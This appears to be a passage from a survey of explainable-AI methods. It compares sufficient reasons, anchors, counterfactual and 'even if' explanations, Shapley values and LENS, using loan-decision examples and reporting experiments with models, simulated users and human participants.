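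Even a correct causal statement can mislead. Suppose an applicant's income of 50,000 and initial deposit of 25,000 lead to savings of 40,000, and the bank approves the loan. If the bank says that the income and deposit are enough, the applicant may decide they don't need such high savings, spend 20,000 and lose the loan. An exact sufficient reason avoids this problem because it holds even if the other facts change. The weaker kind holds only if savings keep following from income and deposit in the usual way, so Beckers wants the bank to list the facts that the applicant must not change.

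Counterfactual explanations need the same kind of warning. Suppose an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 is refused. If their savings stayed fixed, they would need an income just over 100,000 to be accepted. But a higher income also raises savings, so just over 85,000 is enough, as long as they don't spend the difference. Beckers proves that these distinctions disappear when no feature affects another, as in our lending example, but adds that real features are rarely independent.

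Sufficient conditions are more useful to people who like the decision they have. Beckers imagines a loan applicant with an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000. The income alone is enough for approval, so the applicant could spend all the savings and still get the loan. If they moved to a job that paid 200,000, they would need to keep some savings, because that income is not enough by itself. A counterfactual about income would be no use to them here, since their savings are large enough to secure the loan at any income.

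For a refused applicant, the same reasoning gives only negative advice. A better-paid job won't get our applicant a loan while the default stands, and neither will successfully disputing the default while income and savings stay low. Knowing this could save someone a lot of wasted effort, but they still wouldn't know what to do to get a loan.

The lender can largely answer this objection by instead telling the applicant that having no past default and a good income is sufficient for approval. The applicant then has the same two targets as in the counterfactual explanation, but also knows that meeting them would lead to approval even if other facts changed in the meantime.

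### Sufficiency in everyday words

People often express sufficiency with a semi-factual, or "even if" statement, such as "Even if your income and savings had been good, the model would have refused you." According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), semi-factuals have no universally accepted formal definition, but one approach identifies them with the smallest sufficient reasons.

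A sufficient condition gives the facts that must stay the same and covers every possible change to the rest, whereas an "even if" statement in ordinary speech gives only some changes that would have made no difference. "Even if your income had been good, the model would have refused you" is true of our applicant but doesn't mention the default. This difference shrinks as the changes get larger. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) prefers semi-factuals that change as many features as possible, such as telling a job applicant that they would have got the job even if they had asked to work remotely for a salary of at least $5,000. In the lending model, good income and good savings can only help, so if the model would still refuse an applicant who had both, the unchanged facts must be sufficient for the refusal.

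"Even if" also affects what listeners believe about causes. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *Even if Explanations*, review psychological experiments, including one about a man who has an allergic reaction after choosing an ice-cream sundae. When people are told that he would have had the reaction even if he had chosen the banana split, they see a weaker link between his choice and the reaction, and come to think it would have happened anyway.

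A lender could exploit this. In *Even if*, Artelt and Hammer (2022) describe a loan applicant who would still have been rejected with another $500 a month and no second credit card. They warn that someone could use such statements to persuade people that nothing would help. Our applicant might likewise conclude from a true "even if" statement about income that income doesn't matter, although it is half of the other ground for refusal.

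An "even if" statement is safer when it includes its limits. In an example from *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), Mark has been granted a loan and wonders whether he could have had a larger one. His friend Mary asked the same bank for more and was turned down. Mark learns from the suggested explanation that he would have succeeded even if he had asked for $65,000, because his credit score makes him less of a risk than Mary. He also learns that the bank would have refused him at $70,000, so he knows roughly how much he could have borrowed.

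### One ground among several

Whoever writes an explanation can often choose between several true ones. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) describes a bank that refuses a loan to a woman who earns €50,000 a year and tells her that she would have got it on €100,000. This is true, but she would also have got the loan on her present salary if she had been a man. Because either minimal change would reverse the decision, the bank can conceal its bias by mentioning only her salary.

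They make this argument about counterfactual explanations, and it doesn't transfer directly to exact sufficient reasons. Changing the woman's sex would by itself reverse the decision, so an exact sufficient reason, which must guarantee the refusal, has to include the fact that she is a woman. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as sex or ethnicity, could reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. A bank that can produce one sufficient reason without any protected features has therefore shown that it would have made the same decision whatever this applicant's sex or ethnicity.

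A bank can still hide bias in its model. Susan's admission to college, described earlier, was unbiased because the exam and her high grades were enough to admit her, but her other sufficient reason showed that the model favours rich home towns. A college could hide this by citing only the exam and grades for every student like her.

A decision-maker that gives only one sufficient reason could also choose which embarrassing reason to disclose. In another of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a college admits Bob, who has good grades but failed the entrance exam. Good grades and being male are sufficient for his admission, and so are good grades and coming from a rich town. Both reasons contain a protected feature, so the decision is biased, but someone who heard only one reason would not learn about the protected feature in the other.

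This protection applies only to exact reasons and to features that someone has marked as protected. A condition with 95% precision can omit the applicant's sex even if sex decided this case, as long as sex decides few of the other cases the condition covers. A model can also use a permitted feature, such as a postcode, as a substitute for a protected one.

Listing every sufficient reason would remedy this, but there may be exponentially many, so *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) recommends working with the complete reason instead. Once someone has translated the model into a suitable logical circuit, Darwiche and Hirth can compute the complete reason in time proportional to the circuit's size and use it to test the decision for bias, without listing the sufficient reasons. This would suit an auditor, but it doesn't help when the circuit is too large to build, and few applicants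 would want to read the complete reason.

Another remedy is to report what share of cases with the same outcome the explanation covers, as LENS does with its necessity score. In the original lending example, past defaults account for four refusals in five. But that number describes refusals in general, so the lender would give the same number to our applicant, who has two grounds for refusal, and to someone with a good income, who has only one. Telling each applicant how many grounds there were for their own refusal would be more useful.

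When features are yes/no, a lender can easily check whether a decision has more than one sufficient reason, though counting them all may be hard. The lender changes one cited fact at a time, keeps everything else the same and reruns the model. If every change reverses the decision, there is no other sufficient reason, because another one would have to leave out at least one of the cited facts. If any change leaves the decision the same, there is another sufficient reason, and the letter should mention it. For a letter that cites only the default, this check takes one extra run.

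Asher and colleagues prefer to let the applicant ask questions. They model the exchange as a game between an applicant and a bank that wants to withhold the important explanation.

- If the applicant can only ask for another explanation, the bank can go through all the irrelevant ones first, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially.
- If the applicant can also ask about a particular change, such as being a man, the search is shorter but still belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.
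- If the applicant can challenge the bank with a claim that the bank must correct or complete, the number of rounds grows only in proportion to the number of explanations the applicant needs.

In their example of a challenge, the applicant claims that her salary should have been enough. The bank then has to supply the missing fact that the salary would have been enough for a white applicant. These results assume that the bank answers truthfully, which a bank with something to hide may not do unless somebody can check. Still, the results suggest that a right to put a specific claim to the lender is worth more than a right to a second letter.

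### Which fact mattered most

A sufficient reason is a list without weights, and readers may want to know which item on it mattered most. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a model with three yes/no features that gives a positive output when

> 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c ≥ 0.5, where each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

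When all three are present, the total is 0.6. Without *a*, the total could never exceed 0.2, so *a* is necessary. But *a* alone reaches only 0.4, so no single feature is sufficient. The sufficient reasons are {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}. Someone who is given only {*a*, *b*} as the explanation can't tell that *a* is necessary or that *c* could have replaced *b*.

A Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates, would separate them. In the lending example, a fact's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the chance of refusal when the applicant's facts are revealed one at a time in random order. Before any fact is revealed, the chance is 5/8. If the default comes first, the chance rises to 1, a gain of 3/8. If it comes after only one of income and savings, the chance rises from 3/4 to 1, a gain of 1/4. If it comes after both, refusal is already certain and the default adds nothing.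 Employment never changes the chance, so it can be ignored. Among the other three facts, the default is equally likely to come first, second or last, so its average gain is 5/24. The same calculation gives 1/12 each for income and savings. The three values add up to 3/8, the difference between the initial 5/8 and certainty.

The next table compares the two models, again assuming that each feature is independent and present in half of all cases.

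| Model | Fact | Shapley value | Sufficient alone? | Would removing it alone reverse the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Past default | 5/24 | Yes | No |
| Lending | Low income, or low savings | 1/12 each | No | No |
| Lending | Long employment | 0 | No | No |
| Weighted sum | *a* | 11/24 | No | Yes |
| Weighted sum | *b*, or *c* | 1/12 each | No | No |

The values rank the facts sensibly within each model, which a sufficient reason doesn't do. But they don't show how the facts determine the outcome. The default's value is less than half of *a*'s, although the default guarantees its outcome and *a* doesn't. Low income and *b* have the same value, yet low income supports the second ground only together with low savings, while *b* and *c* can substitute for each other. The sufficient reasons contain this information, which anyone predicting the next case needs.

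Mothilal and colleagues also tested whether highly ranked features are necessary or sufficient. They took 200 cases from each of three datasets about incomes and loans, ranked the features with LIME and SHAP, and searched for counterfactuals with two programs. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, changing only one of the top three features changed the prediction in less than half of the attempts, while changing the features outside the top three nearly always did. Keeping a top feature fixed did little to prevent the prediction from being reversed, so its sufficiency score was close to zero.

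The low sufficiency scores are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem. The programs searched for counterexamples, so a feature that secures the prediction in most cases could still score badly, and in many models no single feature should be expected to suffice. The disagreement between methods is a more serious problem. For a model that predicts hospital admissions from more than 200 features, LIME ranked patients' main complaints highest, SHAP ranked demographic features highest, and a method based on counterfactuals chose information recorded at triage. A user who asks for the most important fact will get an answer that depends on the method.

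### Asking for necessity as well

Mothilal and colleagues conclude that a good explanation should be both necessary and sufficient. They base this on a causal definition of explanation by Joseph Halpern, which Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, restate and defend. The definition is relative to a set of situations that the person asking considers possible. Some facts explain an outcome if they meet these conditions:

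1. Setting those facts produces the outcome in every situation in the set.
2. Wherever the facts and the outcome occur together, at least one of the facts belongs to an actual cause of the outcome. An actual cause is, roughly, a smallest group of facts whose alteration would have prevented it, possibly with some other facts held as they were.
3. No smaller part of the explanation meets the first two conditions.
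4. The facts and the outcome do occur together in at least one of the situations.

The second condition adds a weak kind of necessity. In Chockler and Halpern's example, three people can vote for a candidate, and one vote is enough to elect her. If all three vote for her, no single vote was needed, but the first voter's choice still counts as an explanation because it belongs to a group of three votes without which she would have lost. Mothilal and his co-authors require more, namely that the explanation contain an entire cause, so only the three votes together would explain the result. Chockler and Halpern find this unintuitive. They make the same point about photographs, where a cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", as may its tail and hind paws, and either pair is a good explanation on its own.

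In the lending example, the past default is an explanation under Halpern's definition, and so is low income combined with low savings. Neither is an explanation under the stricter version, because the applicant would still have been refused if only the default were removed, or if only income and savings were raised. The stricter version's explanations combine the default with either low income or low savings.

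Chockler and Halpern prove that the second condition always holds when the features don't affect one another, every combination of feature values is possible, and some combination would change the outcome. An exact sufficient reason then meets the whole definition, so a theory designed to capture causes gives considerable support to sufficient conditions. The result doesn't cover features that influence one another, or conditions that hold only with high probability.

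The choice of situations matters too, especially for rare outcomes. If a program looks for brain tumours in scans of the general population, almost any pixel would count as sufficient for the answer "no tumour", because almost nobody has one. Chockler and Halpern suggest considering only patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring the answer to hold with a probability very close to 1. The explanation would then have to cover all the likely sites, much as a radiologist might check each suspicious area, so it is bound to be longer than an explanation of why the program did find a tumour.

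Bharti and colleagues combine the two standards with numbers. Their sufficiency gap is the distance between the model's output for a case and its average output when only the chosen facts stay fixed. Their necessity gap applies when everything except the chosen facts stays fixed, and measures how far the average output then is from the average over all cases. If it is zero, the remaining facts tell the model nothing on balance. They look for a set of limited size that minimises

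> α × (sufficiency gap) + (1 − α) × (necessity gap), where α is between 0 and 1.

Setting α to 1 requires only sufficiency, and setting it to 0 requires only necessity. They also prove that a set with a small combined gap at α = ½ has a large Shapley value if we treat the set as one player and all the other facts as a second. Here are the results for our applicant, with refusal counted as 1.

| Chosen facts | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | Combined, with α = ½ |
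|---|---|---|---|
| Past default | 0 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| Low income and low savings | 0 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| Past default and low income | 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Past default, low income and low savings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the two sufficient reasons has the largest possible necessity gap here, because the other still guarantees the refusal. Only the set of all three relevant facts closes both gaps, and it correctly leaves out long employment.

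The same thing happens with images. Bharti and his co-authors applied their method to a model that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans they show, the sufficient set marked one or two of the bleeds but never all, while the necessary set included at least part of every bleed. In one patient with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient set covered only the left. For a model that detects smiles, the mouth was sufficient. But when they kept the rest of the face and generated a new mouth to match, the new faces were still smiling, because the eyes and dimples indicated a smile.

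*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* ranks each feature by the probability that changes to it are both a necessary and a sufficient cause of a change in the prediction.

A doctor treating the patient needs to know about both lobes, so the omission is serious. However, the combined method found larger sets, and Bharti and his co-authors leave future user studies to show how well their definitions match what people consider important. A larger set can also lose information. An applicant who reads "past default, low income and low savings" may think that the model refused them only because all three were present. The complete reason, "a past default, or low income and low savings", gives the same facts in only two more words.

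## Tests on models and simulated users

The argument for sufficient conditions depends on them being short, but their definitions don't guarantee this. Researchers can check it without recruiting anyone, by using a program to count the facts in a condition. A program can also time the search for the condition and test how often it holds and how many cases it covers. These tests can't show whether a person benefits from reading the condition, because they don't account for fatigue or misreading.

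### How many facts a guarantee takes

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, computed an exact sufficient reason for each of 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets, which had 7 to 60 features (27 on average). The reasons had a mean of 9.0 facts for boosted trees (median 8) and 19.7 for small neural networks trained on the same data (median 15). The program dropped facts one at a time, so shorter reasons may exist for some predictions.

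Eight facts are much easier to read than a full record, but Subercaseaux and colleagues, citing the psychologist George Miller's work on short-term memory, suggest that more than nine features are probably too many. At least half of the tree explanations have nine features or fewer, while at least half of the network explanations have more than nine. This is probably because a shallow tree uses only a few features, whereas nearly every input to a network has some effect on its output.

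Averages from Chagas and colleagues show that the number of features poorly predicts the length of the reason. For each of four datasets, they explained 200 predictions by boosted trees, half from each class. The last column gives the length when the worst-case score must also be at least three-quarters of the case's own score.

| What the model predicts | Features | Facts in an ordinary reason (by class) | Facts with the stronger guarantee (by class) |
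|---|---|---|---|
| Source of a telescope signal | 10 | 6.5 and 3.5 | 8.4 and 5.3 |
| Whether income exceeds $50,000 | 14 | 7.4 and 4.9 | 9.9 and 6.7 |
| Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 22 | 3.2 and 3.3 | 6.1 and 8.0 |
| Whether an email is spam | 57 | 12.5 and 13.3 | 18.5 and 19.1 |

Mushrooms have more than twice as many features as telescope signals, but three facts about a mushroom are usually enough to determine the prediction. The spam model's average confidence was over 90%, but the ordinary reasons guaranteed only about 52% confidence. Adding six more facts raised that guarantee to about 90% but lengthened the explanation to nearly twenty items.

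Lists of changes that flip a prediction are much shorter. In the experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, a minimal list contained about two features on average, with a median of one, for both trees and networks. But such a list is guaranteed to produce a different prediction only for one particular altered case. To guarantee the new prediction more widely, the explanation must also include the facts that have to stay the same. With those included, the mean length was 10.2 facts for trees and 22.6 for networks, slightly more than for the original prediction. A lender's letter stating what would guarantee approval would therefore be about as long as one explaining a refusal, although the applicant would have to change only one or two of the facts in it.

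With networks, even the longer list left only 17% of the features free to take any value without affecting the new prediction, compared with 58% with trees. In 22% of the network cases, the guarantee covered only the single altered case.

### How long the search takes

All of these searches finished within the five-minute limit on a laptop. Finding an exact reason took an average of 1.5 seconds for trees and 0.24 seconds for networks, and the medians were well under a second. This is far faster than the theoretical worst case might suggest. At the growth rate that Bassan and colleagues describe for that case, 50 trees with eight end points each would give about 10⁴⁵ combinations. A solver can evidently rule out nearly all of them without examining them one by one.

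However, the networks were tiny, with at most 1,121 adjustable parameters. For networks that classify images, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compares the usual method with one that starts with a simplified network and restores detail only where the proof requires it. The new method cut computing time by 41% for handwritten digits, 36% for small colour photographs and 56% for traffic signs. The paper also compares the explanations each method had reached after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours).

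A program that deletes facts one at a time can stop early and still return a correct condition, because it removes a fact only after proving that the rest are enough. The condition will be longer than necessary, so a lender with slow software can choose whether to give the applicant a longer condition sooner or a shorter one later.

Running times also depend heavily on the solver. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) compares two programs on 20 datasets. One program computed a single explanation, of a type specific to tree models, within the time limit for every prediction by boosted trees, while the other did so for only 21%. A long running time may therefore be due more to the software than to the difficulty of the task.

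### Rules for language and image models

Anchors only needs to run a model, without the full description that exact methods require. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) used Anchors to explain several image networks and two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and the older BERT, which classified film reviews and news items. For the language models, rules made of individual words covered only 3% to 5% of the altered copies of a text. The paper also tested Qwen2.5-VL, which answered yes/no questions about pictures. Its rules covered 10.5% of the altered copies and had a precision of 75%, well short of the 95% that Ribeiro and his co-authors aimed for.

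Liu and his co-authors then built the rules from larger units, such as whole objects in a picture or themes in a review. Other AI models identified these units and produced copies without them, for example by repainting a photograph to remove a child. For Qwen2.5-VL, coverage rose to 21.8% and precision to 93%. Across all the models, coverage rose by an average of 11 percentage points and precision by 13.

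The better rules take longer to compute because every altered copy requires a call to an image generator or a language model. When Liu and colleagues gave each method the same amount of time, a combination of object-based explanations was less faithful than simpler methods when that time was very short, but more faithful when it was longer. The altered copies were also imperfect, though 97% of them contained the requested content.

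Researchers have also looked for sufficient sets inside language models. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that between 2 and 21 internal components, out of tens of thousands, were enough to reproduce a prediction when everything else at that position was set to zero. No random set of the same size reproduced any prediction, so size alone doesn't explain the result. The search sometimes ended without finding a sufficient set. The components are parts of the model, so a user can't check a new input for them to learn what to expect, though they may help an engineer decide where to look.

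### Simulated users

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues tested explanations on simulated users. They trained a logistic regression, a boosted ensemble of 400 trees and a small neural network on each of three datasets, which covered income, re-arrest after prison and loan repayment. A simulated user received the explanation of one prediction and then tried to predict the model's output for unseen cases.

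The user with an anchor made a prediction only when the rule applied. A "naive" user with a LIME explanation applied the weights to every case. A third user also had LIME but predicted only when the weights gave a confident enough answer. The researchers set the confidence cut-off separately for each model so that this user's precision matched the anchor user's. The ranges below cover the three models for each dataset.

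| Dataset | Precision, anchor | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchor | Coverage, LIME with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6–96.2% | 79.6–81.0% | 7.6–10.7% | 17.3–21.6% |
| Re-arrest | 93.4–95.8% | 65.7–76.6% | 1.1–6.8% | 1.5–17.3% |
| Loan repayment | 96.7–99.7% | 77.0–80.2% | 16.6–28.6% | 5.4–12.2% |

Anchors score higher in the precision columns, but the naive user had to predict every case, while the anchor user could skip most of them. Being right 96% of the time on a tenth of the cases is not obviously better than being right 81% of the time on all of them. The coverage columns give a fairer comparison because both users have the same precision in them. LIME covered more cases for five of the nine models, and anchors covered more for the other four.

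LIME's weights therefore contained about as much usable information as the anchors did, but an anchor comes with its own cut-off. Ribeiro and his co-authors found LIME's cut-offs by looking at the test answers, which no real user could do, and the best values ranged from 67% to 91%. This supports the claim that a rule's limits are clear, but doesn't show that a rule gives the user more information.

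The low coverage is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to understand a model as a whole. For the boosted trees that predicted re-arrest, an anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average. Ribeiro and his co-authors therefore wrote a procedure that picks anchors one at a time to cover as many cases as possible between them, and ten anchors chosen this way covered about half. Ten average anchors would cover 48% if none overlapped, so the chosen ones must be broader than average or hardly overlap. Ten short rules that cover half the cases seem useful to an auditor, but a refused applicant gets only one rule and has no reason to want the others.

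A simulated user follows every rule perfectly and instantly, so these results show the precision a careful reader could achieve. Experiments with people are needed to measure how much of that precision real readers achieve, and how quickly.

### LENS against three other methods

In 2022, Watson and colleagues compared LENS with Anchors on 100 applicants from a German credit dataset with nine features, requiring a precision of at least 90%. Anchors returned a rule below that threshold for 14 applicants, while LENS did so for none.

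The settings used for Anchors allow a 10% chance of missing the threshold, so 14 misses in 100 could easily be due to luck. LENS avoids misses by testing every candidate set, which is practical here because nine features form only 512 sets. The result shows what an exhaustive search can achieve when there are few enough features.

They also tested whether the features that SHAP ranks highest are sufficient for the prediction. For 50 credit applicants and 25 emails, they compared SHAP's top one to nine features with the best LENS set of the same size. The LENS sets had a higher probability of sufficiency at every size. This is unsurprising because LENS, unlike SHAP, chooses sets for their sufficiency, but it shows that the features at the top of a SHAP list may not be sufficient for the prediction.

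The comparison with DiCE, a program that proposes several different counterfactuals for one case, used 50 people from a census dataset. For the vast majority, LENS found changes that stayed closer to the person's original feature values, though such changes aren't necessarily easier to make. DiCE found no undominated option that LENS had missed. Ignatiev and his co-authors report a similar result for exact methods, whose minimal flips changed no more features than DiCE's suggestions in 87% of cases for trees and 80% for networks.

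Testing every set is impractical with many features, but Watson and his co-authors reply that the search can often skip most sets. If the user always prefers a smaller set to a larger one that contains it, LENS can skip every set that contains one it has already accepted.

A case with many features may still have a short explanation, as the mushroom example shows, and finding one is not necessarily hard. With 57 features, a computer could test every set of up to three, since there are only about 31,000. But proving that the list of conditions is complete becomes impractical, and completeness was LENS's advantage over Anchors.

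### When is a sufficient condition short?

Conditions are short when a few features dominate the model and the case has extreme values for them. In the loan repayment data, a low enough credit score was sufficient by itself for the model to predict a bad loan. For middling scores, the rule also had to include the loan size. This probably explains why anchors covered so many more cases in that dataset than in the other two.

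If many features each contribute a little, an exact condition has to be long, but a probabilistic one may be short. Subercaseaux and his co-authors construct a model with 1,000 yes/no features. One feature is worth 1,000 points, the others are worth one point each, and the model predicts yes at 1,250 points. For a case with every feature present, a condition that guarantees the prediction must include 251 features, the large one and any 250 of the rest. But if each of the other features is present in half of all cases, the large feature alone is enough more than 99.9999% of the time, because about 500 of the others will usually be present.

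The shorter explanation depends entirely on that assumption. If each small feature were present in only a fifth of cases, about 200 would usually be present, and the large fact alone would lead to the same prediction less than once in a thousand times, although the 251 facts would still guarantee it.

The choice of what replaces the missing facts can have just as large an effect. Watson and his co-authors give the example of a model that labels the words "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as a negative review. With Anchors, which replaced words at random, six of the seven words were needed to secure that label. With LENS, which replaced words with a placeholder for unknown words, either "choose" or "even" alone was enough, so the length of the explanation depended on the replacement method as well as the model.

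Counts of facts are comparable only between explanations that use the same units. A rule that lists one object in a photograph counts as shorter than a rule that lists five patches of the same object. When LENS treats the first sentence of an email as a single feature, a condition with one "fact" may contain twenty words.

Sufficient conditions are longest for borderline cases. The nine-condition anchor from Ribeiro and his co-authors concerns a married blue-collar worker in his late twenties or thirties, whom the model gave a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. The anchor had to include his age, education, marital status, occupation, family relationship, race, sex, country and capital losses. It left out only his type of employer, capital gains and working hours. Hardly anyone else fits that description, so a reader learns little from the rule except that the prediction was close.

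Exact reasons are long for such cases too, because they include a fact from every minimal flip. If changing any one of nine facts could reverse the prediction, the reason must include all nine, and each gives a counterfactual explanation with a single change. The applicants with the longest sufficient conditions will therefore often be those who could get a different decision by changing one thing, and a lender would do better to tell them what it is.

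## Experiments on whether people predict a model better and faster

The main evidence that sufficient conditions take less effort to use is an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues on 26 students who had taken, or were taking, a machine-learning course. The students worked with two models, one predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and the other whether a released prisoner will be re-arrested. For each model, they browsed ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation and later a second. They tried to predict the model's output for ten new cases before seeing any explanations and again after each one. Each student saw anchors for one model and LIME's weighted lists for the other.

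Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students to predict only when they were very confident, and to answer "I don't know" otherwise.

| Model | Explanations seen | Predictions that were right | Cases answered | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 |
| Income | One LIME list | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
| Income | One anchor | 100% | 43.1% | 13.0 |
| Income | Two LIME lists | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 |
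| Income | Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 |
| Re-arrest | None | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| Re-arrest | One LIME list | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| Re-arrest | One anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| Re-arrest | Two LIME lists | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| Re-arrest | Two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |

Students with anchors took less time in every comparison, between a fifth and nearly three-quarters less. Their advantage in accuracy was less consistent. On the income model, it was large after one anchor but gone after the second explanation. On the re-arrest model, it appeared only after the second explanation.

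The students also predicted which of five answers a model would give to questions about a photograph. With anchors they were right 93% of the time on one photograph and 99% on the other, compared with 58% and 76% with LIME. They were again faster with anchors, but answered only about half as many of the questions.

### The cases students skipped

A typical student with one LIME list got six out of ten cases from the income model right, got three wrong and skipped one. A typical student with one anchor got four right, got none wrong and skipped six. The anchor result is better for a loan officer who can run the model whenever the rule doesn't apply, because a skipped case does little harm and a confident mistake may do a lot. It is worse for someone who has to give an answer for every case.

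We can compare the two kinds of explanation on equal terms by assuming that each student guessed at random on every case they skipped. Both models have only two outputs, so these guesses would be right half the time.

| Model and number of explanations | Score with LIME | Score with anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 66% | 72% |
| Income, two | 81% | 73% |
| Re-arrest, one | 77% | 62% |
| Re-arrest, two | 64% | 71% |

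Each method does better twice, so the students' answers don't show that anchors contain more information about a model. On the re-arrest model, students would have scored 71% by this scoring method before they saw any explanation, more than they scored with one anchor. That anchor made them much more cautious, and they gave fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

Skipping may also account for some of the speed. A reader can quickly see that a rule doesn't apply and choose "I don't know", whereas a reader with a list of weights can always get an answer by doing the sum. Ribeiro and colleagues don't report separate times for answered and skipped cases. Skipping probably isn't the whole reason, though, because students with two anchors for the income model answered more cases than students with one and were still quicker.

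The students must also have used something besides the rules, or seen unusually broad ones. In the simulations on the same income data, the average anchor applied to about one case in ten, yet students shown one anchor answered four cases in ten without a mistake. They had already seen ten of the model's predictions, and they probably had their own ideas about who earns more than $50,000.

### A test in which nobody could skip

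Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required students to answer every question, because a score that ignores skipped cases favours explanations that cover few cases. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten returned for a second test with different data and a different kind of explanation. One neural network predicted income from census records, and another labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation, including LIME and anchors.

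The students did two tasks. In the first, they studied 16 of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 predictions with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the second, they saw a case, the model's prediction for it and an altered copy of the case, and predicted the model's output for the copy. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

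The table shows how many percentage points students gained after seeing explanations, with the margin of error at 95% confidence. The first two columns of results divide the answers by type of data, and the last two divide the same answers by task.

| Explanation | Income records | Film reviews | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
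| Anchors | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |

Before seeing the explanations, students predicted correctly about 71% of the time on income and 63% on reviews. LIME's gain on income records is the only statistically significant one in the table. The margins around LIME's and anchors' gains on income overlap for most of their length, so this isn't good evidence that LIME beats anchors. The evidence that LIME helps is also inconclusive, because Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons (five explanations on two types of data). If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as LIME's about 13% of the time.

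The experiment does cast doubt on the size of the benefit in the earlier study, and forced answers are only one reason for the difference. Hase and Bansal also chose equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so that students couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer. Their income model was right about 83% of the time, so on ordinary cases a student who could tell who earns over $50,000 would predict the model well without understanding it. Ribeiro and colleagues drew their test cases at random, so their students could benefit from knowing the true answer.

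The number of explanations may have mattered too. One or two rules are easy to remember, but Hase and Bansal showed students 16 explained cases and didn't let them look back while predicting new ones. Some students said it was hard to remember what they had learned. A rule is only useful if the reader remembers exactly when it applies, so not being able to look back could remove its main advantage. A loan officer who could consult a printed list of rules would not have this problem.

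Anchors had a different disadvantage on the altered cases. In one example, the model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review began "A teary film", and the model labelled it negative. The anchor gives no prediction for a review without "bittersweet", so students had to guess. After students saw an explanation of any kind, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were right, and no method improved on their earlier answers. Similarly, the applicant who knows only that a past default is enough for refusal can't tell what would happen without the default.

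Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods will have to distinguish sufficient from necessary factors. They compared accuracy but not speed, so their results don't show whether anchors save time.

### Ranges instead of single points

A person needs a condition for the other outcome to predict what happens when the cited facts change. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues tested two ways of giving people such a condition. They recruited 252 participants online in the United States to play refused loan applicants. The model's four features were the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan's size and its term.

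Half of the participants saw a single altered application that the model would approve, for example with an income of $854. The other half saw a range for each of the four features, such as an income between $412 and $1,013, and the model was guaranteed to approve any application within all four ranges. Together, the ranges are an exact sufficient condition for approval. They are more flexible than a list of recorded values because the applicant can meet them in many ways.

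Everyone answered twelve questions, four of each of these kinds:

- which of three changes was most likely to get an application approved;
- whether the model would approve a new application;
- which feature of an approved application was most likely to cause a refusal if it changed slightly.

Participants with ranges got 9.24 questions right on average, compared with 5.46 for those with single points. The difference was significant for each kind of question. If both "somewhat likely" and "very likely" counted as correct on the second kind, and the third offered all four features, someone guessing would get a little over 4 right. The single points therefore seem to have helped very little.

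Participants' descriptions of how they worked show why. Of the 127 who had ranges, 59 said they checked whether an application fell inside them. Of the 125 who had points, 45 said they judged how close an application was to the point, assuming that closer applications were more likely to succeed. That assumption can fail, because the model may refuse an application very near the point and approve one farther away. Some participants with ranges assumed that meeting more of them made approval more likely. VanNostrand and colleagues agree, but point out that the guarantee applies only to applications that meet all of the ranges.

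The type of explanation, ranges included, had no detectable effect on response time, but the display format did. Participants took 6.0 minutes to answer the twelve questions with number lines, 7.0 with a table and 8.2 with sentences. Only the difference between number lines and sentences was significant. The format had no clear effect on how many questions they got right. A lender could therefore save applicants time by drawing the ranges on number lines instead of describing them in a letter.

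The test was well suited to ranges because nearly every question concerned an application that differed from the single point. But real applicants will also rarely match a single point, such as an income of exactly $854. It is unclear whether participants benefited from the guarantee or just from having more information. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an earlier loan experiment in which people understood a model better after seeing several altered cases than after seeing one, even though separate cases don't guarantee anything about the cases between them.

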